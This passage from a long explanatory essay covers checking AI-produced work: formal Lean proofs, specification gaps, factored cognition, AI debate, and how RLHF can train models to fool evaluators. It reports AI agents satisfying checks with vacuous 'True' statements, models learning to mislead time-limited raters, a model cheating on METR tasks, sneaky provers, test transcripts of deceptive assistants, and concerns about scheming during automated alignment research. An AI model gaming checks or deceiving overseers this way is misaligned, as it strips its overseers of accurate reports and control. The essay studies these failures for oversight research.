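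The statement also depends on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Loeffler and Stoll published the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), 16 months before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to make the proof easier.

| Question | What people did | What programs did |
|---|---|---|
| Does the statement say what mathematicians mean? | Experts in Lean and number theory vetted it | Nothing |
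| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people tried it on their machines | Lean compiled it without errors |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Members of the community put the statement in a separate file | Two tools compared it with the theorem in the proof |
| Does the proof use extra assumptions? | Mathematicians read the list of axioms | Lean found only the three standard axioms |
| Is every step valid? | Volunteers ran the checkers | Several checkers, including con-leche, accepted the proof |

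Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that all 8,322 Mathlib files were identical to the official ones, because an altered definition could change the meaning of the statement. The proof checker Con-leche took three minutes and 15 seconds to check about 1.5 million declarations (definitions and theorems). There were two problems, but neither was a rejection of the proof. An older version of Con-leche had declined to check it because that version did not support one of the constructions, and another checker needed a higher step limit for five of the 175,187 files.

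Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. It included an explanation of why the five main theorems are stated correctly and a scan of the source files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a shorter version of about 76,000 lines. Its theorem statements were identical to the originals, so people did not have to interpret them again. Six kernels accepted this version after a five-hour run.

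Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose AI had helped to find the proof. The kernels that checked the proof are ordinary programs that anyone can run. Using Claude Code would be worrying if Claude had judged the proof itself. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof file.

### When the statement is harder to check

Most AI-written theorems don't come with a statement that experts settled a year earlier. Xena gives the example of the Hodge conjecture, whose formal statement relied on more than 10,000 lines of code in addition to Mathlib. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite groups. The definitions needed for its statement take up about 5,600 lines of an AI-generated library. Reading them at 150 lines per hour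 would take about 37 hours, and the reader would also have to work out how they fit together.

The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional, or sporadic, groups. The best evidence that the statement was correct was that Axiom's system had proved it. This is good evidence against some errors, because if the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But a definition that made the list too long, or counted too few groups as simple, would make the theorem easier to prove.

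Several studies have found mismatches between formal statements and what their authors meant. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examined about 10,000 problems from five collections used to test AI provers. Automated checks produced 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases a program could certify the fault, for example by finding a counterexample or showing that nothing could meet the theorem's conditions. These numbers are not error rates, because the collections included several versions of the same problems and some warnings were harmless. One common trap is that subtracting natural numbers in Lean never gives a result below zero, so 2 − 3 = 0.

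Vacuous theorems also occur in research. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a formal proof about the behaviour of particles. One statement in it referred to a class of test functions that contained only the function that is zero everywhere, so the statement held trivially. Lean accepted it, and a human reviewer caught the mistake.

A translated theorem can pass automatic checks without saying what the original says. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes an attempt to translate published theorems into Lean automatically. At first, a file only had to compile, and all five files in the first run were empty. The developers then required a real declaration, and the system produced a definition that was just the word "True". After they tightened the rules again, it defined the right concept but left out the theorem. A later file contained only half of the theorem.

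Sometimes the formal code covers less than the paper. Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the main theorem, according to Xena. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume that Lean had checked its main result.

Checks for faithfulness can also raise false alarms. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) examined 54 statements that compiled but had failed a test of faithfulness. Lean proved that four of them were equivalent to versions that human reviewers had accepted. Because any two true statements imply each other, the researchers required the proof in each direction to use its starting assumption. In another case, the accepted version was a literal translation of a problem that was false as written, while the rejected one added the condition that made it true.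 Whether adding the condition counts as an error depends on whether a translation should follow the author's words or intention.

Tools can reduce how much people have to read. LeanTrail, described in *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026), finds a few formal statements that might match each claim in a paper, then has an AI model judge whether they do. Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest rechecking a random sample of such judgements, which would show how often people and AI systems get them wrong.

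### Knowing that a theorem is true without knowing why

A proof checker can make people certain of a theorem without helping them understand it. Rubinstein's guide to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 265 pages long by 22 November. It deduces the hypothesis from an inequality about powers of primes, which it reduces to 13 further claims without proving any of them outright. The Lean proof establishes what is needed, but people still had to turn that part into mathematics they could follow. *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), another reading guide, also places the main difficulty in one estimate about primes.

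People need to understand a proof of the Riemann hypothesis if they want to know whether its method would work on another problem, but not if they only want to use the result. Understanding a proof also gives them a second way to check the statement. Anyone who followed the proof of `sqrt_not_fraction` would notice that it never uses a or b, which is very odd for a theorem about the fraction a/b.

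Proof checkers can help people understand a proof. When Johan Commelin and colleagues formalised a theorem by Peter Scholze, who still had small doubts about the proof, they verified and simplified it without fully understanding it. According to slides from Lean (2026), Scholze called the software "an assistant in navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is". People can safely try removing or rearranging parts of a formal proof because the checker will reject the result if they break it. The shortened proof of the Riemann hypothesis has less than 1% as many lines as the original. At 150 lines per hour, reading it would take about three months of full-time work, though understanding it would surely take longer.

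### Verified software and its specification

Programmers can use proof checkers too. They write a specification, a formal statement of what a program should do, and then prove that the program meets it. Suppose the specification of `columnMoved` requires that, for any two valid positions, the column at position `from` ends up at position `to`. The method meets this specification. The call with the swapped arguments still passes two valid positions, so the proof remains correct even though the program records the wrong move.

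A specification of the whole feature would catch the mistake. It could require that after a user drags a column, the program's record always has the same order as the screen. This short requirement works even with the extra setting in the third file, because it describes the result instead of how the parts produce it. But someone has to think of it and decide, for example, what should happen if two windows show the same list in different orders. As a specification covers more cases, its parts can conflict or leave gaps.

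*CompCert4Lean* (2026) shows what can go wrong in a large project. CompCert is a compiler with a formal proof that it translates programs correctly. AI agents spent six weeks moving it from another proof assistant to Lean. The first full audit found 1,091 statements that had turned into "True". A build of the whole project had seemed successful, but it had compiled only one file, which imported none of the translated code. The project also had missing premises, hidden default settings and parts that did not match each other.

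The team found these faults partly by reading the code and partly by running examples and comparing the results. They repaired them before starting on the remaining proofs. In the end, they accepted the specifications on engineering judgement, without a formal proof that the Lean version matched the original.

Sometimes the proof covers only a model of the program. Amazon's cloud computing company, AWS, uses Lean to verify Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. According to Lean's website, the developers prove security properties of a model, then run the model and the real software on the same inputs to see whether they agree. The proof covers every input to the model, but the real software could still behave differently from the model on inputs the developers haven't tried.

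### Work without a formal statement

For much of what AI systems produce, nobody can formally state what would make it correct. A proof checker can't determine whether a summary is fair, whether legal advice suits a client or whether a research question is worth pursuing. There is also no accepted formal definition of what makes an AI model honest or safe to release.

Other work is only partly formal. A checker could verify the statistical theorem behind a medical study, but not that the researchers recorded the patients' symptoms correctly. Code can be proven to return the right answer and still be too confusing to maintain. Even in mathematics, a formal proof does not show that a result is new or that the paper credits earlier work properly.

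Gusev and Bernal Neira encountered this difference when they let AI agents do research in several fields. The agents proved some of their theoretical results in Lean, but also proposed laboratory experiments that nobody had tried. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that they would need months to fully review everything the agents produced.

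## Breaking AI work into questions that human judges can answer

People have to judge reports, plans and other work that a proof checker can't verify, even when the work is too long or complex for one person to judge alone. Factored cognition is a proposal for how they could do this. Someone splits a hard question into sub-questions, a different person answers each one after seeing only the material needed to answer it, and someone else combines the answers. If a sub-question is still too hard, someone splits it again. In principle, nobody has to keep more than a small part of the work in mind.

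As an invented example, suppose an AI system writes a long report that advises a city to replace its diesel buses with electric ones to save money. Four judges each get one question:

1. Does an electric bus cost €150,000 more to buy than a diesel one?
2. Does it save €20,000 a year in fuel and repairs?
3. Does it last ten years?
4. If the answers to questions 1 to 3 are all yes, does the city save money?

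One judge looks at price lists, one at the results of a trial in another city and one at maintenance records. All three answer yes, and each is right about the pages they saw. The fourth judge sees only these answers, works out that ten years of savings come to €200,000, and approves the report's conclusion.

The error is in how the parts fit together. Buses in the trial drove 60,000 kilometres a year, but this city's buses drive only 40,000. If savings are proportional to distance, each bus would save about €13,300 a year, or €133,000 over ten years, which is less than the extra cost of buying it. The city's figure appears in a chapter on charging points that none of the judges read. Splitting the question made this delocalized defect impossible for any of the four to find.

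Question 2 would be better worded as "Would a bus in this city save €20,000 a year?" The judge would then need to see both distances. But whoever writes the question has to realise that distance matters, and if the AI system that wrote the report also writes the questions, it may overlook distance in both.

### Early trials with people

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested this kind of judging on Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and short quotes, and a second expert added quotes against it. Each judge saw a single step, such as one subclaim with its quotes, and estimated how likely it was to be true. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step seemed likely enough.

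Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotes, the procedure classified 34 of 49 claims correctly (69%). It accepted one of the 25 false claims but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Ought chose the cut-off for "likely enough" after seeing the judgements, and two other settings gave 59% and 55%. The judges disagreed so much about individual steps that Ought called the method brittle.

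Longer work gives judges more chances to raise false alarms as well as to miss errors. If one rejected step is enough to reject a claim, and judges wrongly reject a sound step 10% of the time, a true claim with four steps has a 66% chance of being accepted (0.9⁴), and one with 20 steps has a 12% chance.

Ought also examined nine false claims that the judges had accepted under one of the settings. In eight of them, the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the film made political statements and the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic approach to history, not its political statement. The judge of the final step overlooked this gap despite seeing all the subclaims together.

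OpenAI used a similar approach to train GPT-3 to summarise novels, described in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). A program cut each book into passages, and the model summarised each passage. It then summarised groups of these summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People compared alternative summaries, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. They judged each summary only against the text the model had summarised, so they didn't need to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting the data from people who had read the whole book would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

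Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of it. The best model's summaries were on average much worse than those written by people, although just over 5% of them scored six out of seven. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than summaries at any single stage, because they contained mistakes from every stage.

One mistake involved a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote "her hand in marriage". A judge with the same passage would have no reason to object. At the next stage, the judge compares the new summary with the mistaken one and finds that they agree.

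Wu and colleagues also describe how information can be lost without anyone making a mistake. A novel may show growing resentment through small details in many chapters, each too minor to include in a chapter summary. The summary of the book then leaves out a major theme. Judging every summary separately wouldn't reveal this, since each one is a reasonable summary of its own text.

### Letting an AI system divide the questions

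In these trials, people or a fixed rule decided how to split the work. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini split it instead. The model divided each question into an average of about nine subtasks, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer. If its confidence was below 80%, a person had to answer that subtask. The model sent people only a fifth of the subtasks, though they could also correct its other answers. It then combined the results into a final answer.

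The full collection had 1,886 questions from nine sources, and 420 people answered them without this help. The decomposition experiment was much smaller, with 59 people and 191 questions on which the model had low confidence. Xu and colleagues used 69 of these questions to adjust their methods and reported results for the other 122.

The reported gains were 10 percentage points on searching for facts, 25 on reading long texts and 18 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. These gains are over people working unaided, not over the AI model working alone. The table shows how many questions each approach answered correctly, taking the majority answer when several people answered the same question.

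| Type of question | Questions | People unaided | AI alone | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact search | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Long reading | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Detecting deception | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 |

The three gains amount to two, four and two questions. Over all 122 questions, decomposition did worse (30%) than unaided people (35%) or the AI model alone (38%).

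Fact search is the most encouraging case, because decomposition beat both the AI alone and unaided people, and people answered almost half of the subtasks. Many of these questions required several separate facts that a person could look up one at a time. With long reading, people answered only 0.5% of the subtasks and decomposition only matched the AI alone, so its gain over unaided people is weak evidence about human judgement.

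The approach worked poorly on the graduate-level science questions. Most required people to consider several expert constraints together, such as a molecule's symmetry and its spectrum. Such problems are hard to split into subtasks, though the participants were not specialists and may simply not have known the chemistry. On some questions, the model assigned high confidence to every subtask, sent none to people and reached the wrong answer.

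For the deception questions, participants read a transcript and had to say whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. In one transcript, an assistant acting as a tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini divided this task into ten subtasks on topics such as weeds and ground cover, none of which covered the assistant's behaviour. In another, an AI agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the 14 subtasks covered topics including spreadsheet columns and checking payments.

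Xu and colleagues report a change of zero points on deception in their introduction, but their detailed results show that the number of correct answers fell from nine to zero. Random guessing would have got about eight of the 17 right. The people in this experiment had no real chance to detect deception, because the model had left out the question they needed to answer.

### Higher accuracy but fewer corrections

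*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), a larger study by some of the same researchers, tried to prevent this. Google's Gemini, which split the work into subtasks, stated the overall objective and explained why each subtask was relevant. People could also review the final answer. The study covered 3,957 questions on subjects such as deception, bias and unsafe plans by AI agents, and 416 people took part.

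With three people answering each question, accuracy was 62.5% without help and 64.5% with decomposition. But on questions that Gemini got wrong when working alone, accuracy fell from 36.2% without help to 21.8% with decomposition. Out of every 1,000 questions, Gemini alone would get about 366 wrong. Unaided people would answer 132 of those correctly, and people using the decomposition would answer 80. Their overall accuracy was still higher because they did better on questions that Gemini could already answer.

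People caught fewer of the AI system's mistakes with decomposition, recognising 85% of unsafe plans compared with 90% unaided. An organisation that looked only at overall accuracy would miss this and conclude that the method had helped.

Automation bias may explain part of this. On questions about cultural knowledge, the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people were mostly reviewing its answers instead of giving their own. Shi and colleagues warn that their comparisons are observational and don't establish what caused the differences. The effect varied greatly between topics, and accuracy on questions about bias and fairness rose by over 30 percentage points.

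Another approach is to keep the human and AI answers separate and choose between them. Choosing the correct answer whenever at least one was right would score about 77%, compared with 63% for Gemini alone. Shi and colleagues tested many rules for choosing, based on signals such as human and model confidence. On average, even the best rule for each setting did slightly worse than always using the answers of whichever was more accurate overall, the human or the AI.

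### Critiques and debate

A critic can spare the judge from considering every part of the work. In the bus example, a critic could point out that the trial's buses drove 60,000 kilometres a year while the city's drive 40,000, and give a page number for each figure. The judge then only has to compare two lines, without the search that makes delocalized defects so hard to find in code and proofs.

Critiques can also mislead. Perhaps the city plans to use its electric buses only on its longest routes, where buses do drive 60,000 kilometres a year. A judge who saw only the critique would wrongly reject the report. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and can reply to each other, and a person decides which answer is right.

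*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* illustrates this with a large change to a program. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The author of the code defends it by tracing the function step by step. The critic then objects to one step, a call to a library function, and the author cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the live system runs a different version of the library from the one documented. The judge can now settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the change.

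Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, prove that a judge can decide a debate about a calculation with s elementary operations by inspecting at most log₂(s) + 3 bits of it, or about 23 bits for a million operations. Repeated halving shows roughly how this is possible. Suppose two debaters disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps. Each says what the result was halfway through. If they agree on that, the dispute must be about the second half, and otherwise it is about the first. They then do the same with the disputed half, and after 20 rounds one step is left for the judge to check. This works only if the honest debater knows the correct result at every halfway point.

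### How well debate has worked with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the mixed results of earlier debate experiments. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not improve judges' accuracy on hard reading questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see. Debate then worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that when debaters had no such advantage, judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered directly.

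Two later experiments with people had better results for debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, and their accuracy rose from 63% to 70% after an AI debate. Among people whose views matched the scientific consensus, a single adviser lowered accuracy from 63% to 56%, while debate raised it from 64% to 71%.

Carro and colleagues used less familiar subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules). They arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about their subject. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed, for instance, will probably misjudge a statement about how the United States regulated them. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

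Accuracy in the debate group rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In the group with a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. Debate seems to have helped people correct mistaken beliefs, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started ten points lower, which left it more room to improve.

Participants were more often right when they were confident. Carro and colleagues combined the data from two of their experiments and found that 61% of all verdicts after debate were correct, compared with 75% of those in which the participant was at least 85% confident. But participants were that confident in only 28% of verdicts, so an organisation that relied on those alone would leave most questions undecided.

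Debate did not reliably improve accuracy when a weaker AI model replaced the human judge. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% with debate. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, but that fall was not statistically significant.

### Arguments with an error that neither side can find

Debate also depends on the debaters being able to find the error in an argument. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how this can fail, which is called the obfuscated arguments problem. In experiments where people debated physics questions in front of human judges, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument in which every step looked plausible. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, so at least one step had to be wrong, but neither could tell which.

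Barnes and Christiano illustrate this problem with RSA-2048, a huge number made by multiplying two primes. A computer can quickly show that it is not prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that it is prime picks a smaller number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no factors below X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to know which. If the honest debater disputes one anyway, the dishonest debater splits that range in two again. Eventually the judge has to check a small range that almost certainly contains no factor.

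The honest debater also has a good argument. A reliable test shows that the number is not prime, and a long proof shows that the test is reliable. But the dishonest debater can claim that this proof also has an error they can't find. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument whose steps hold up when anyone checks them.

In this example, the judge could learn that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime, and so become suspicious of the dishonest argument. Barnes and Christiano therefore don't expect this example to be a problem in practice. They are more worried about the physics questions, such as those about icebergs and a train on a circular track, because they saw no such difference between the honest and dishonest arguments there.

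They also describe how a debater can construct an obfuscated argument. The debater picks a claim that would probably be true if their answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue that the claim supports their answer, then find support for the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false claims to support almost any conclusion, without needing to know which claims are false.

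Small questions weren't always easy for the judges either. In some honest arguments, the debaters' largest disagreement on a final question was whether a statement was about 100% or 96% likely to be true. Judges often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable to expect.

Part of the problem is that experts often know things they can't easily write down. A physicist may recognise the right answer from experience but need hundreds of steps to justify it to a layperson, and may not be able to find an error in an argument that long. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument if it is short enough to search for errors, or if it is robust, meaning that its conclusion could be wrong only if many of its steps were wrong.

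### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* addresses this problem by no longer requiring the critic to find the error. The prover splits a claim into subclaims, and the estimator assigns each a probability of being true. The prover then chooses a subclaim whose probability it disputes, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in the next round. In the last round, a person settles one small question. The prover earns a reward for correctly pointing out errors in the estimator's probabilities, and the estimator loses the same amount.

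Suppose the prover's claim depends on ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can say that each subclaim is 90% likely to be true but that they are not all true, so the overall claim is false. To gain much, the prover has to identify a subclaim for which 90% is badly wrong. The one it chooses will probably be true, which makes the estimate wrong by only ten percentage points. If the prover splits that subclaim in the same way, the next estimate is wrong by only about one point, so the prover gains very little from obfuscation.

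The guarantee that honest provers can win depends on certain assumptions. An honest prover must be able to answer every question its argument raises, which rules out arguments that rely on expert intuition. The argument must also be stable. It has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. A lower ρ means a more robust argument.

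Suppose the claim is that most of 99 published studies support a drug. If 66 of them do, 17 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, and ρ is about 4. If only 50 do, one mistake is enough, and ρ is 50. If the conclusion required all 99 studies to be right, ρ would be 99. Counting studies may be misleading if many of them share the same data.

When a true claim has no stable argument, the prover loses and the judge rejects the claim. This is safer than accepting false claims, but it rules out a lot of useful work. Programs and proofs are particularly difficult, since one wrong step can ruin them. A programmer could argue from many overlapping tests, so that the case for the code doesn't depend on any one of them. But in the version of the column change with the extra setting, every test could pass if nobody thought to switch the setting on.

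The estimator's work also grows quickly with the number of subclaims. In the theorem, each additional subclaim multiplies one factor in the amount of work by eight, so ten subclaims contribute a factor of about a billion. The prover therefore has to use only a few subclaims at a time.

The 2025 version of the main theorem contained an error caused by a faulty definition of stability. Three other researchers found and corrected the error, and became co-authors of the version published in July 2026.

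### Sampling the evidence

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler method for the same class of problems. The prover states which subclaims are true. If the critic then shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, the prover loses. Alternatively, the critic can choose a subclaim at random for the next round, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument.

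Suppose a prover argues that most papers in a field support a conclusion by claiming that two thirds of them do. If no more than half actually do, at least a quarter of the papers the prover counts as support don't support it. Each random check of those papers therefore has at least a 25% chance of exposing the lie, and ten checks have at least a 94% chance. If the prover instead claims only 50 papers out of 99, a single false one could overturn the majority, and a random check would have only a 2% chance of finding it. The critic would object that this second argument is too sensitive to a single error.

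Suppose each of the 99 papers depends in turn on a majority of 99 pieces of evidence, with the same two-thirds support. There are then 9,801 pieces of evidence, but a random path through the argument has at least a 1 in 16 chance of reaching a false one, so about 50 repetitions are enough to be 95% sure of catching the lie. Following random paths doesn't reduce the amount of checking for a proof that debaters split in half ten times. Its stability is 2 at each level, so the chance of reaching a single wrong step is 1 in 1,024, and the proof has 1,024 steps.

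Unlike prover-estimator debate, this method works for every question, not just on average, and the critic doesn't have to adapt to the prover's strategy. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it uses the judge's answers to questions but no information about how the judge reaches them.

These theorems also assume that the judge answers the final questions correctly. Ought's judges often disagreed about a single step. Carro and colleagues cite work by Voudouris and colleagues showing that dishonest debaters could win if judges make systematic errors. Using several judges may help, especially if they make different mistakes. When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of small groups of people, accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 62.5% after it.

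## What happens when AI is trained and trusted on limited human judgement

A reviewer who misses the swapped arguments in the column change lets a bug into one program, but a rater who misses them while helping to train an AI model may lead it to swap arguments in thousands of others. The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, multiplies the effect of each rating. Developers train a second model to predict people's ratings, then adjust the first model until its answers get high predicted ratings. If raters tend to overlook a certain kind of mistake, that mistake probably won't lower an answer's predicted rating.

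### Which errors survive training

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes 1,000 programs. A mistake makes 100 of them crash, and in another 100 the model has swapped two arguments. Reviewers catch 80% of the crashes and 20% of the swaps. Suppose also that each round of training reduces each kind of mistake by the share that reviewers catch.

| | Crashes | Swaps | Mistakes caught | Detection rate |
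|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| After one round | 20 | 80 | 32 | 32% |
| After two rounds | 4 | 64 | 16 | 24% |
| After three rounds | 1 | 51 | 11 | 21% |

Training on this flawed judgement still helps a lot, cutting the total from 200 mistakes to 52. But nearly all the remaining mistakes are swaps, so the detection rate falls by more than half, even though the reviewers are as careful as before and the programs are no more complex. Reviewers catch 11 mistakes and miss 41, but an organisation that still assumed a detection rate of 50% would conclude that about 11 had got through.

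This version assumes that the model can do the task correctly once training discourages a mistake. If it can't, it will still produce some wrong answer, and training can push it towards whichever kind reviewers approve more often, without any intention to deceive. Reviewers approve 20% of the programs that crash and 80% of those with a swap. A model that shifted all its failures to swaps would still get 200 programs wrong, but reviewers would miss 160 of them instead of 100.

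Training can also go better than either version. A model that loses reward for a few swapped arguments might learn to check argument order everywhere, including where reviewers would never have noticed a mistake.

### An experiment with time-limited evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens in practice, using two models that were small even at the time. One answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. For each question, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right, though most people would need about 15 minutes just to read the passage. The other model wrote programs. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

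For the reading task, the researchers tried two rewards. One predicted people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and the other predicted the general preferences of users who compare models' answers on the website Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they didn't have enough human ratings, so they rewarded programs for passing each problem's two simplest tests. Evaluators in a pilot study had also relied mostly on a few simple tests.

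| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before and after training | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models hardly got better at the tasks, but evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their answers. This is closer to the case in which one kind of failure replaces another. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

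After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote wrong programs that passed all the evaluators' tests. One of these passed only 27% of the full set of tests for its problem. The program written before training passed 58% but was easier to recognize as wrong. Training also made the wrong programs more complex, with fewer separate methods and more branching, so evaluators found it harder to follow the logic and had to rely on their tests.

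Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540), so lack of effort doesn't explain the change. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the change.

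The programming result is the less surprising of the two, because training directly rewarded the model for passing simple tests. The evaluators also worked under time limits, so the experiment shows what happens when people have to judge quickly, as many paid raters do. An evaluator with an hour and the whole passage might have resisted the more persuasive arguments.

More capable models have since found shortcuts that affect measurement as well as training. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, estimated how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete with a 50% success rate, measuring length by the time a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR has little confidence in either figure, but an evaluator who hadn't noticed the cheating would have reported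 the higher one, which is more than 20 times the lower.

### Training models to write solutions people can check

Rewarding a model only for correct answers avoids rewarding it for persuasion, but it can make the model's work harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model this way on grade-school mathematics. It became very accurate, but it started solving each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge a solution became slower and less accurate as training went on.

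The researchers then tried to train a large model, the prover, to write solutions that were easy to check. A much smaller model, the verifier, judged them. In each round, the verifier first learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers. The prover then practised two roles. It was rewarded most for correct solutions that convinced the verifier when it played the helpful role, and for wrong solutions that did so when it played the sneaky role. The verifier's training material for the next round included these solutions, so the verifier had to learn to catch subtler mistakes.

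Suppose a problem says Ann has three more apples than Ben. A sneaky solution could write this as B = A + 3 instead of A = B + 3 and do all the later algebra correctly. A reader would catch the mistake only by comparing the equation with the problem. One of the sneaky solutions in the study made this type of mistake, translating words into the wrong equation.

By the end of training, people could judge the helpful solutions about as well as solutions from before training, and the helpful solutions were substantially more accurate. They were still less accurate than solutions from the model trained only to be correct, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

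Solutions that a small model could check were also easier for people to check, which is encouraging because developers could then do most of this training without human raters. But the sneaky solutions also seemed to get better at fooling people, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Training was unstable when the verifier was too small, and a verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that people found hard to read.

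A more basic limitation is that the training needs problems with known answers. These are easy to find in school mathematics but much harder to find for work such as a research plan or a policy report, where people most need help judging. Even in mathematics, accuracy and readability still conflict, as the poor exposition of some answers in First Proof's third batch suggests.

The legibility tax may be partly avoidable. Kirchner and colleagues suggest letting one model reason in whatever way works best and training another to turn the result into an explanation people can follow. Barkallah and colleagues divide the work in a similar way by rewriting finished proofs as modules. In both approaches, the rewriting can add or hide mistakes.

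### When AI agents do the safety research

One proposal for making very capable AI systems safe is to have AI agents do a growing share of alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that this could produce convincing but wrong safety assessments, even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

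In one plan, each generation of AI agents works with people to study the next. Together they estimate how likely the new agents are to be scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys the new agents, which then help to assess their successors. One bad assessment could therefore affect all the later ones.

Such an estimate is hard to check because nobody can safely give an agent the chance to do serious harm and see what it does. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty in invented situations, and judge how much the results reveal about how an agent would act if the situation were real. Experts can disagree in that judgement, and they can also all be wrong in the same direction.

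The argument then follows two routes, the first of which concerns errors in individual pieces of research. If developers train agents on human approval of these judgements, the errors that remain will mostly be ones that people miss, like the swaps in the earlier example. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals the test to the model being tested. A reviewer who checked the experiment's design and statistics might never think about the file's name.

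They expect two other factors to make such errors harder to catch. Agents can produce far more research than people, which pressures reviewers to hurry, and review rates in software have already fallen as output has grown. Later, the research may also use concepts that people can't follow at all.

### Ten sound papers and a wrong conclusion

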